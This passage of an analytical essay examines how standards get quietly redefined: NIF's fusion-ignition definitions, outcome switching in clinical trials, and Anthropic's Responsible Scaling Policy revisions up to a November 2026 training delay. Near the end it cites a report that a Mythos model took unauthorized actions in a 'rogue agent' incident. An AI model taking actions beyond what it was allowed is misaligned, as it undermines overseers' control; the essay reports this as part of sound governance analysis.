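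The August 2021 shot is harder to classify because it met nine formulations of the Lawson criterion for ignition but, with a target gain of 0.72, did not meet the 1997 definition. It yielded eight times as much energy as any earlier NIF experiment. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report the 0.72 in their abstract, and their table of ignition tests marks the 1997 definition "No". They argue that target gain measures something other than alpha heating, and that people had equated the two for simplicity, partly because good methods for testing the physics directly did not yet exist.

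That is a fair scientific argument, and the team had not simply picked the easiest test. Two shots from early 2021 had already passed one of the published criteria with near certainty, at a target gain below 0.1, and the team did not count them as ignition. But public descriptions of the August shot changed even though the data did not. At the time, the laboratory placed it "at the threshold of fusion ignition", according to World Nuclear News' *Laser fusion approaches the milestone of ignition*. The announcement of the papers a year later, *Three papers highlight results of record 1.3 megajoule yield experiment* (2022), put it at the threshold of gain instead and credited it with "achieving scientific ignition". In *LLNL's Breakthrough Ignition Experiment Highlighted in Physical Review Letters*, Osolin (2024) wrote on the laboratory's website that a different shot, in December 2022, had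 achieved ignition for the first time, implying that the August shot had not.

### December 2022 and the record since

On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 MJ to the target, which released about 3.15 MJ, a target gain of 1.5. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) describes this as the first laboratory shot to pass scientific breakeven, meaning a target gain above 1. In her 2023 talk *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, Kritcher said the result "now meets all definitions for ignition".

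| Experiment | Target gain | Ignition by the Lawson criterion? | Ignition by the 1997 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the campaign, 2012 | Under 0.002 | No | No |
| Fuel gain above 1, announced 2014 | About 0.01 | No | No |
| August 2021 | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| December 2022 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the record yield, 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light on 7 April 2025 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments*, 2026). It still stood in spring 2026, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026). The previous record, 5.2 MJ in February 2024, was above the 5 MJ level of the milestone that the NNSA removed from the campaign in 2012. Higher yields may have to wait because damage to the optics has forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy, as Brunton told the facility's users in *National Ignition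 Facility Update* (2026).

### Why the outside definition helped

The scientists needed intermediate measures. When a shot returns less than a five-hundredth of the laser energy, target gain is little help in deciding what to fix, whereas fuel pressure, fuel gain and the ignition threshold factor can show whether a design change is working. But each of these measures can also make a headline, and a laboratory that depends on Congress for money has a strong incentive to seek publicity.

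The 1997 definition limited the damage. The people who wrote it did not run the experiments, and the campaign had copied it into its own plan, so nobody could plausibly claim in 2012 that 2.5 kilojoules was ignition. A second National Research Council panel adopted the same definition in 2013, even though dropping it would have been convenient. Few AI developers work under a standard like this. Anthropic, for example, judges for itself whether its models have reached its threshold for automated AI research.

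The definition probably worked only partly because outsiders wrote it. The council never ruled on a shot. Livermore measured its own yields and applied the definition itself, which worked because the definition is a ratio of two quantities that several instruments can measure. A vaguer definition would also have needed an outside judge.

### What a target gain above 1 leaves out

The 1997 definition says little about generating power. A fusion plant must get more electricity out than it uses, which requires

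*G* × *η* × *ε* > 1,

where *G* is the target gain, *η* is the share of the electricity that the laser turns into light on the target, and *ε* is the share of the fusion energy that the plant turns back into electricity. NIF's *η* is about 0.007. If *ε* is 0.4, a typical value for a power station, *G* would have to exceed 350, and the record is 4.13. Even then the plant would have nothing left to run its other equipment. With a laser that was 10 percent efficient, the required gain would fall to 25. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, while in 2012 the laboratory rated NIF for just over 50 high-energy, high-power shots a year.

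The committee described NIF's type of laser as too inefficient for a power plant, but recommended going ahead because ignition would be valuable for weapons research and would help others design better lasers. A target gain of 1 was a sensible threshold for those purposes. Reporting the 2022 result as "net energy gain" is misleading without stating that the comparison is with laser light, since that shot returned about 1 percent of the electricity it used.

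## Switched outcomes in clinical trials

A clinical trial can fail on the measure it was designed to test and still look like a success if the researchers report a different measure without mentioning the change. This practice, called outcome switching, is probably the most closely studied form of quiet redefinition. It also has the most developed remedy, a public register where researchers record the measures they plan to report, with a date, before the trial starts. Registration has made it possible to prove switching, but the evidence that it prevents switching is much weaker.

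### Why the primary outcome comes first

A trial's primary outcome is the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked, such as deaths within a year. Researchers choose it in advance and try to recruit enough patients to detect a worthwhile effect on it. They usually measure many secondary outcomes too, such as symptoms, side effects and days in hospital. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time.

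The 5 percent applies to a single test. If researchers test a useless treatment on ten independent outcomes, the chance that all ten correctly show nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Half of all false positives make the treatment look harmful, so the chance of at least one false benefit is lower, at 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. Outcomes in real trials also tend to be correlated, which usually lowers the chance further. But a researcher who can choose the outcome after seeing the data still has a much higher chance of a false success than the 2.5 percent from a single test.

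Suppose a trial measures ten outcomes, and the primary outcome shows no effect but one of the secondary outcomes is statistically significant. The researchers can present the significant result as the main finding and leave the primary outcome out of the paper. Every number they print may be correct, but readers cannot tell that the main finding is the best of ten results.

### A dated public record

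The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration, with outcomes stated in advance, a condition of publication in its members' journals. Researchers can edit an entry, but the site keeps dated copies of earlier versions, so anyone can compare the outcomes listed before the trial began with those in the published paper.

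Researchers may still change a trial's outcomes after it begins, but CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse, requires them to report any such change and give their reasons. Reporting the change makes it an open revision rather than a quiet redefinition. A change log for an AI safety policy has much the same purpose.

### COMPare's check of 67 trials

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether leading journals enforce these rules. They checked all 67 trials that five journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol (the trial's detailed plan) dated before the trial began or, if they found none, the last registry entry from before then. They then searched the paper for each planned outcome, and counted any openly declared change as correct reporting. Each trial took one to seven hours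 to check.

The 67 trials had 97 planned primary outcomes and 818 secondary ones, almost 14 per trial. Of these, 19 primary and 367 secondary outcomes appeared nowhere in the papers, and four more primary outcomes appeared only as secondary ones. Researchers also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. (*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives slightly different totals for COMPare, 354 unreported and 357 added.) Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy, and 13 left out a primary outcome altogether.

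| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
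| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The New England Journal had by far the best record of reporting primary outcomes, but it rejected every letter, so a journal's willingness to publish criticism is a poor guide to how well it reports trials. The figures for the BMJ and Annals come from too few trials to say much about either.

COMPare did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better, but a 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite has some evidence. Across 27 earlier studies, a median of 31 percent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies looked at statistical significance and found that switching favored significant results in half the trials. The COMPare team also added two outcomes to its own study after the fact, and declared both in the paper.

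### How the journals answered

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, some only online. The Lancet took 150 days on average to print the letters it accepted, although it gives readers only two weeks to submit one.

The New England Journal's editors wrote that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that space was limited, and that any interested reader could compare the documents. Limited space is a weak excuse when authors reported an average of five unplanned outcomes per trial. Few readers will spend the several hours it takes to check a paper. JAMA's editors said that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries.

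Editors at Annals argued, reasonably, that registry entries are often vague or outdated and that protocols are a better guide. But none of the five Annals trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began, so outsiders could not make the comparison the editors preferred. For one trial, the paper stated that the protocol was available on request. When the COMPare team asked for it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. Annals later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

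Only one of the 58 letters led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes, a 149-word notice in the BMJ. The New England Journal told reporters that COMPare had made six mistakes about one trial, but Goldacre and colleagues reject all six. They are not neutral in that dispute, but they published all their working and have acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### Good reasons to change an outcome

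In a companion paper, also called *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues analyzed replies from 20 of the trial teams. Only eight clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, but several teams had sensible reasons for what they had done. One had incomplete results for a liver test because some blood samples had broken down. Another had split length of hospital stay into survivors' stay and time until death. Without that change, a treatment that killed patients quickly could have appeared to shorten their stay. This looks like a real correction that the team needed only to mention in the paper, but it did not do so.

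PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, had a better defense than most. Its investigators replied that they had registered every reported outcome before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. Researchers can't pick outcomes because they favored the drug before they know who received it, so the false-positive calculation above largely doesn't apply to this trial. COMPare still counted the changes as discrepancies because CONSORT's rule covers every change after a trial begins. COMPare's totals therefore measure non-disclosure and probably overstate how much researchers were picking favorable results. But readers can't distinguish a blind change from an opportunistic one unless the paper gives the date and the reason.

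Another team objected that COMPare had counted each date on which patients filled in a questionnaire as a separate outcome. This produced 21 undeclared outcomes in that trial, apparently most of the 25 that COMPare found in the BMJ. Choosing among dates gives researchers another way to pick a good result. But scores from the same patients on the same questionnaire are closely related, so 21 of them leave much less room for false positives than 21 independent outcomes would.

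### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
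|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | None | All |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to promote those results to main outcomes, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported success, close to the earlier rate. This is consistent with earlier researchers having switched outcomes, but it doesn't show that they did, because Kaplan and Irvin did not compare the earlier papers with their original plans.

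Kaplan and Irvin state that their data cannot show that registration caused the fall, and they considered other explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparison treatments don't explain it. Better routine care might, since it leaves less for a new drug to improve. The NHLBI's greater involvement in running its later trials might also have contributed.

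The paper's tables give further reasons to doubt that registration explains the fall in successful trials. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication and all of the later ones were, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so an entry there probably did not fix their outcomes before they began. The success rate had also fallen before the journal editors' 2005 rule. One of the 13 trials published from 2000 to 2004 found a benefit, as did one of the 12 published afterwards. The number of trials that found a reduction in deaths from any cause, an outcome that is very hard to redefine, also fell from five to at most one, though that difference could easily be chance.

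Significant benefits on the primary outcome are also uncommon in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found them in 33 of 120, so the earlier 57 percent looks unusually high.

COMPare is better evidence on whether a public record prevents switching. Its trials appeared ten years after the editors' rule, in journals that publicly endorsed CONSORT, and 87 percent of them still had undeclared discrepancies. Registration may have reduced switching, and it let outsiders prove when switching had occurred, but it did not stop authors from departing from their plans without telling readers. Prevention would require someone to compare each paper with the trial's plan before publication. Journals are well placed to do this because they can hold a paper until its authors explain any mismatch.

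### Unposted results and unused fines

US law deals with the related problem of researchers never posting their results. A 2007 act requires researchers to register most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. Early safety trials and small feasibility studies of devices are exempt. Most of the half a million studies on the site fall outside these rules, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

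The FDA normally begins with a pre-notice, a letter asking for voluntary correction. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the company or researcher 30 days to fix the problem or risk a fine. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine at $14,724 per study per day. A year in violation could therefore cost a trial's sponsor about $5.4 million.

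The FDA has never imposed such a fine, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, an article that the campaign group TranspariMED updated in November 2026. By April the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In July, the table of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight, and its penalties column was empty. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency also sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October. These may have been only pre-notices, since in a letter to Duchesnay the FDA mentions "potential noncompliance" and asks the company to review its records. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to start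 imposing fines. The FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

In April 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law still had no posted results. According to an independent tracker, the share is 21.5 percent. The FDA also said it had emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED blames much of the difficulty on the law's poor drafting, which forces officials to study each trial's files to work out whether the law applies. It also considers deliberate concealment less common at universities, where researchers simply gain little from publishing a failed trial.

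The legal duty may still have some effect without fines. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 110 of the 124 diabetes-drug trials covered by the law had posted results (88 percent), compared with 177 of the other 687 (26 percent). The two groups differ in other ways too, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the law. A formal notice can also work quickly. Acceleron Pharma, the first company to get one, submitted its missing results within a day, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Notice Threatens Second Sponsor with Heavy Fines*. But Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took longer on average than the one-year limit to report results.

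Researchers can also avoid the deadline because the one-year period runs from a completion date that they enter in the register themselves. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues in which some teams left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. The FDA chose whom to email in 2026 by searching for trials more than a year past their completion date, so it could easily have missed trials like these.

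## Anthropic's commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable AI models if its safeguards fell behind. It loosened the details over the next two years and withdrew most of the promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic announced the main change and argued for it at length, so the revision was largely open, but readers can find some smaller changes only by comparing the texts. Nine months after version 3.0, the company delayed training its next model and presented the delay as its own choice.

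### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summed up the first RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing ..." without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safety procedures for them, it would pause training or delay release until it could meet them. Including training made the commitment much stronger than a promise about products, since thieves can steal an unreleased model.

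The 2023 text had a narrow exception for an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have come close to meeting this description. In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

The promise could only work if Anthropic noticed a dangerous ability in time, so the policy also set testing requirements. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. It would also test every three months, because developers can make a finished model more capable with better prompts and further training. Its warning tests had to trigger early enough that a model would still need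 at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

These numbers leave a safety margin. Suppose a model trained with effective compute *C* falls just short of the warning level. The next test comes at 4*C*, and the dangerous level is at 6*C* or more, so Anthropic would get its warning with a factor of at least 6/4 = 1.5 in effective compute to spare.

### Looser testing and a wider exception in version 2.0

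Version 2.0, from October 2024, extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how quickly models would improve. The first policy had required testers to use 1 percent of a model's training compute to draw out its abilities. Version 2.0 required only that they match the effort a real attacker would make. It kept the fourfold interval, but without the buffer, nothing guaranteed that the next test would come before a model reached the dangerous level.

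Anthropic listed all of these changes in the policy's changelog. It said the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing well, and that the science was too immature to support a precise buffer. The policy also became stricter in one respect, as Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required itself to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. If it could not make that case, it would treat the model as having crossed them.

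On the same day, Anthropic admitted on its website to four lapses under the old policy. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced some of the autonomy-testing tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which did not make clear whether an amendment was required. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. And it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.

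Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right for the three-day delay. The missing buffer is more serious because the early warning depended on it, but the company admitted that it had promised something it turned out not to know how to do. In three of the four cases, version 2.0 also relaxed or clarified the rule. A company that rewrites a rule to fit its own conduct deserves some suspicion, but Anthropic let readers judge by publishing the lapses alongside the new rules.

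Anthropic was less open about its exception for competitors. Under a footnote in the version 2 policies, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This exception is far wider than the one for a rogue state, because a careless company could trigger it. Anthropic introduced the changelog as a list of the most notable changes, but the exception isn't in it. Anthropic also wrote there that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

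### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the current one. The promise was meant to stop the company from reaching a new level of danger before deciding how to recognize that level. Anthropic explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

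Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it). The standard had previously excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to cover, and version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

On its website the company called this a minor revision, but the definition is broad. A "sophisticated" insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has continuing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The main text still lists internal employees among the attackers the standard covers, but the footnote excludes the employees best placed to steal a model.

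Anthropic activated ASL-3 later the same month, so it had relaxed the standard shortly before first having to meet it. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the risk of biological weapons came mainly from many users getting around a released model's safeguards. This is a reasonable argument about one kind of misuse, though one stolen copy could also reach many people.

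The timing matters because version 2.2 still had a detailed rule on pausing. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally or more capable model until the security standard was in place. An easier standard made such a pause less likely. Anthropic did not state in the changelog whether its security would have met the older wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change prevented a pause.

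### How version 3.0 ended the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its competitors do. It will promote the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
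|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability | Treat the model as having crossed the threshold | Report whether Anthropic believes the model has crossed |
| The required safeguards are not ready | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | No general duty to delay |
| A model could help expert teams develop new biological weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but not yet defined | At least ASL-3 protections, applied to more uses; stronger security recommended to the industry |
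| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, while admitting the risk and pressing for regulation | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |

The stronger security in the third row is roughly what RAND, an American research institute, calls Security Level 4 (SL4), the second highest of its five levels. Version 2.2 did not name SL4, but it required protection against theft by states before a model could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.0 lists this kind of protection among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plan for models that could speed up research this much includes security research projects, much more thorough logging of its internal work, and tests of its models' behavior, but it does not guarantee that Anthropic will reach SL4 before it has such a model.

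Anthropic kept much of the old policy. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, to keep the yearly outside review, and not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems and agreed to show unredacted Risk Reports to most of its staff. It also promised to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains nonbinding goals.

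Version 3.0 also has two commitments to delay, and both depend on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument. Anthropic must then match their level of protection before going ahead. A third commitment, to copy a competitor's better safeguards if they are affordable, requires no delay.

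Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also the one it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

### What Anthropic announced and what it left to close readers

In a long announcement published the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic (2026) described the split between company plans and industry recommendations, called the roadmap's goals nonbinding, and admitted that parts of its original strategy had not worked. The word "pause" does not appear in the announcement, but it does appear in the policy's introduction, where Anthropic argues that one company pausing alone could make the world less safe. But a reader would have had to compare versions 2.2 and 3.0 to find out exactly which duties had been removed.

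Anthropic did not make it easy to see what changed in version 3.0. Version 2.2 required the company to record any differences from the previous version in a changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Anthropic's website has marked-up comparisons for the smaller updates (2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), but none for 3.0.

| Version | Change | Where a reader could find it |
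|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Six months between tests instead of three | Changelog |
| 2.0 | Exception for a competitor's weak safeguards | A footnote in the policy |
| 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Changelog, but not the website summary |
| 2.2 | No protection required against insiders with access to weights | Changelog, with the broad definition in a footnote |
| 3.0 | Separate company plans and industry recommendations | Announcement and policy introduction |
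| 3.0 | No general rule on pausing training | Implied in the introduction; clear from comparing the texts |
| 3.0 | Uncertain test results no longer count as a crossing | Comparing the texts |
| 3.0 | No thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons | Comparing the texts |
| 3.0 | No promise to tell the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 | Comparing the texts |

The new treatment of uncertain results is probably the most important change that Anthropic did not point out. Under version 3.0, a model is highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it is, so doubt no longer counts against the company. Version 3.0 also omits a promise to prepare for a training pause and run exercises for such emergencies, and it no longer lists the ability to carry out cyberattacks as one that needs continuing assessment. Some of these duties may survive in Anthropic's other documents or in law,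 but a reader of the announcement would not know that Anthropic had removed them from the policy.

After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 tightened the policy slightly by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the split.

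### Why Anthropic says the old rule could not work

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing is a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on every leading developer. It argues that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

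This argument is plausible, but it does not explain why Anthropic had to remove the rule. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a reckless competitor went ahead. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic describes the old policy as requiring safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but this leaves out the exception. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. It could have kept the pause and used the exception when it needed to.

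The argument that the rules were unworkable is stronger. Anthropic had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

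Under version 2.2, this uncertainty could have forced a pause without any proof of danger, because Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed if it was unsure. Anthropic expected the next biological threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, so it faced a growing chance of having to meet a standard it had never defined. It considered defining the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected the idea because it "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". Doing so would have been a quiet redefinition, and the company deserves credit for choosing a more visible change.

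Anthropic's evidence that the higher standards were impossible is weaker. It quoted RAND's judgment that SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". But the security it moved into the industry recommendations is roughly SL4, one level below. RAND's judgment does not show that Anthropic could not reach SL4, although doing so might still take too long or cost too much for one company.

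Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year, made a third argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believed that the implied promise to stop even if competitors did not was distorting the company's incentives and planning. Such a promise discourages the company from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, and it can lead staff to spend their time meeting the letter of an old rule instead of working on the most useful safeguards. Version 3.0 makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but it also requires the company to do less after admitting it.

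### Whether the promise was binding

Critics complained that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding when they wanted people to trust the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic was right to admit the change, but held that a company faces consequences for going back on even a soft commitment, however good its reasons.

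Commenters on Karnofsky's post disagreed about what the promise had been. One quoted an earlier essay on policies of this kind, which said developers would delay a model "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The commenter conceded that the essay did not explicitly say a developer would stop alone, but thought it would be odd to read it as a promise to delay only if everyone else did. Others could point to the same essay's passages on escape clauses and the need for government action.

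Both readings have some support in the policies. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend the RSP, and from version 2.0 the policy included the exception for competitors. But Anthropic also called the policy a public commitment, wrote that it "will pause training" under certain conditions, and offered the policy as a model for other companies and regulators. An ordinary reader would have taken this as a promise that applied to Anthropic whatever its rivals did. The exception was in a footnote to a rule about amending the policy, where few people would have looked for it.

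Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, favor revising such policies. But besides their concern about self-grading, they point out that Anthropic had presented some of the new industry recommendations as unilateral commitments in the old policy.

Comparing the old and new wording does not show that Anthropic would have missed a commitment without version 3.0. The company wrote that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If that was correct, version 2.2 would not have required a pause in February 2026 either. But Anthropic made that judgment itself, and two weeks earlier it had warned that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated research. The comparison will also become less useful over time, because nobody can say what ASL-4 would have required of later models.

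### Calvin's criticism and the delay of November 2026

The dispute resumed in October 2026, after a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine reasons to doubt the company, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them in full. Most concerned the bill, Anthropic's spending on computing power and its use of AI to speed up AI research. The fifth was that Anthropic had abandoned, in version 3.0, its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk.

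In a long reply, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that Anthropic had made mistakes but defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strong filters against biological misuse and support for a California safety law. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also cited holding back a model called Mythos for four months. Amodei argued that these sacrifices far outweighed Calvin's examples. They are evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts large costs for safety, but they don't answer Calvin's complaint about the RSP, that the company had given up an obligation to do so.

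Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had already paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, in one of which a Mythos model took unauthorized actions. On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay, this one not prompted by an incident. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

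*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. The company also adopted a trial rule against using a new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days after training. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

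These steps are the best evidence so far for Anthropic's side of the argument. The company delayed its most important project while its competitors continued, and Amodei described the decision as proactive. His stated reason closely resembles the old rule, under which training would stop until security had caught up. A company that had removed the rule to race without restraint would have had little reason to take these steps.

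It is less clear how much caution the delay involved. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls the announcement a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) dismisses the 14-day wait as inadequate.

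The six-week delay is also fairly small compared with Anthropic's reported acceleration before it. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported a monitoring group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss either. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on 19 November, and that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One day's share price proves little, however, and a longer delay that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be the real test of voluntary caution. Six weeks may not be long enough for that to happen.

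Outsiders also cannot easily check what the company did. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of training and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another answered that a fake pause would be so damaging that someone inside would probably expose it. That is a reasonable guess, and Anthropic's rules protecting staff who raise safety concerns make it more plausible.

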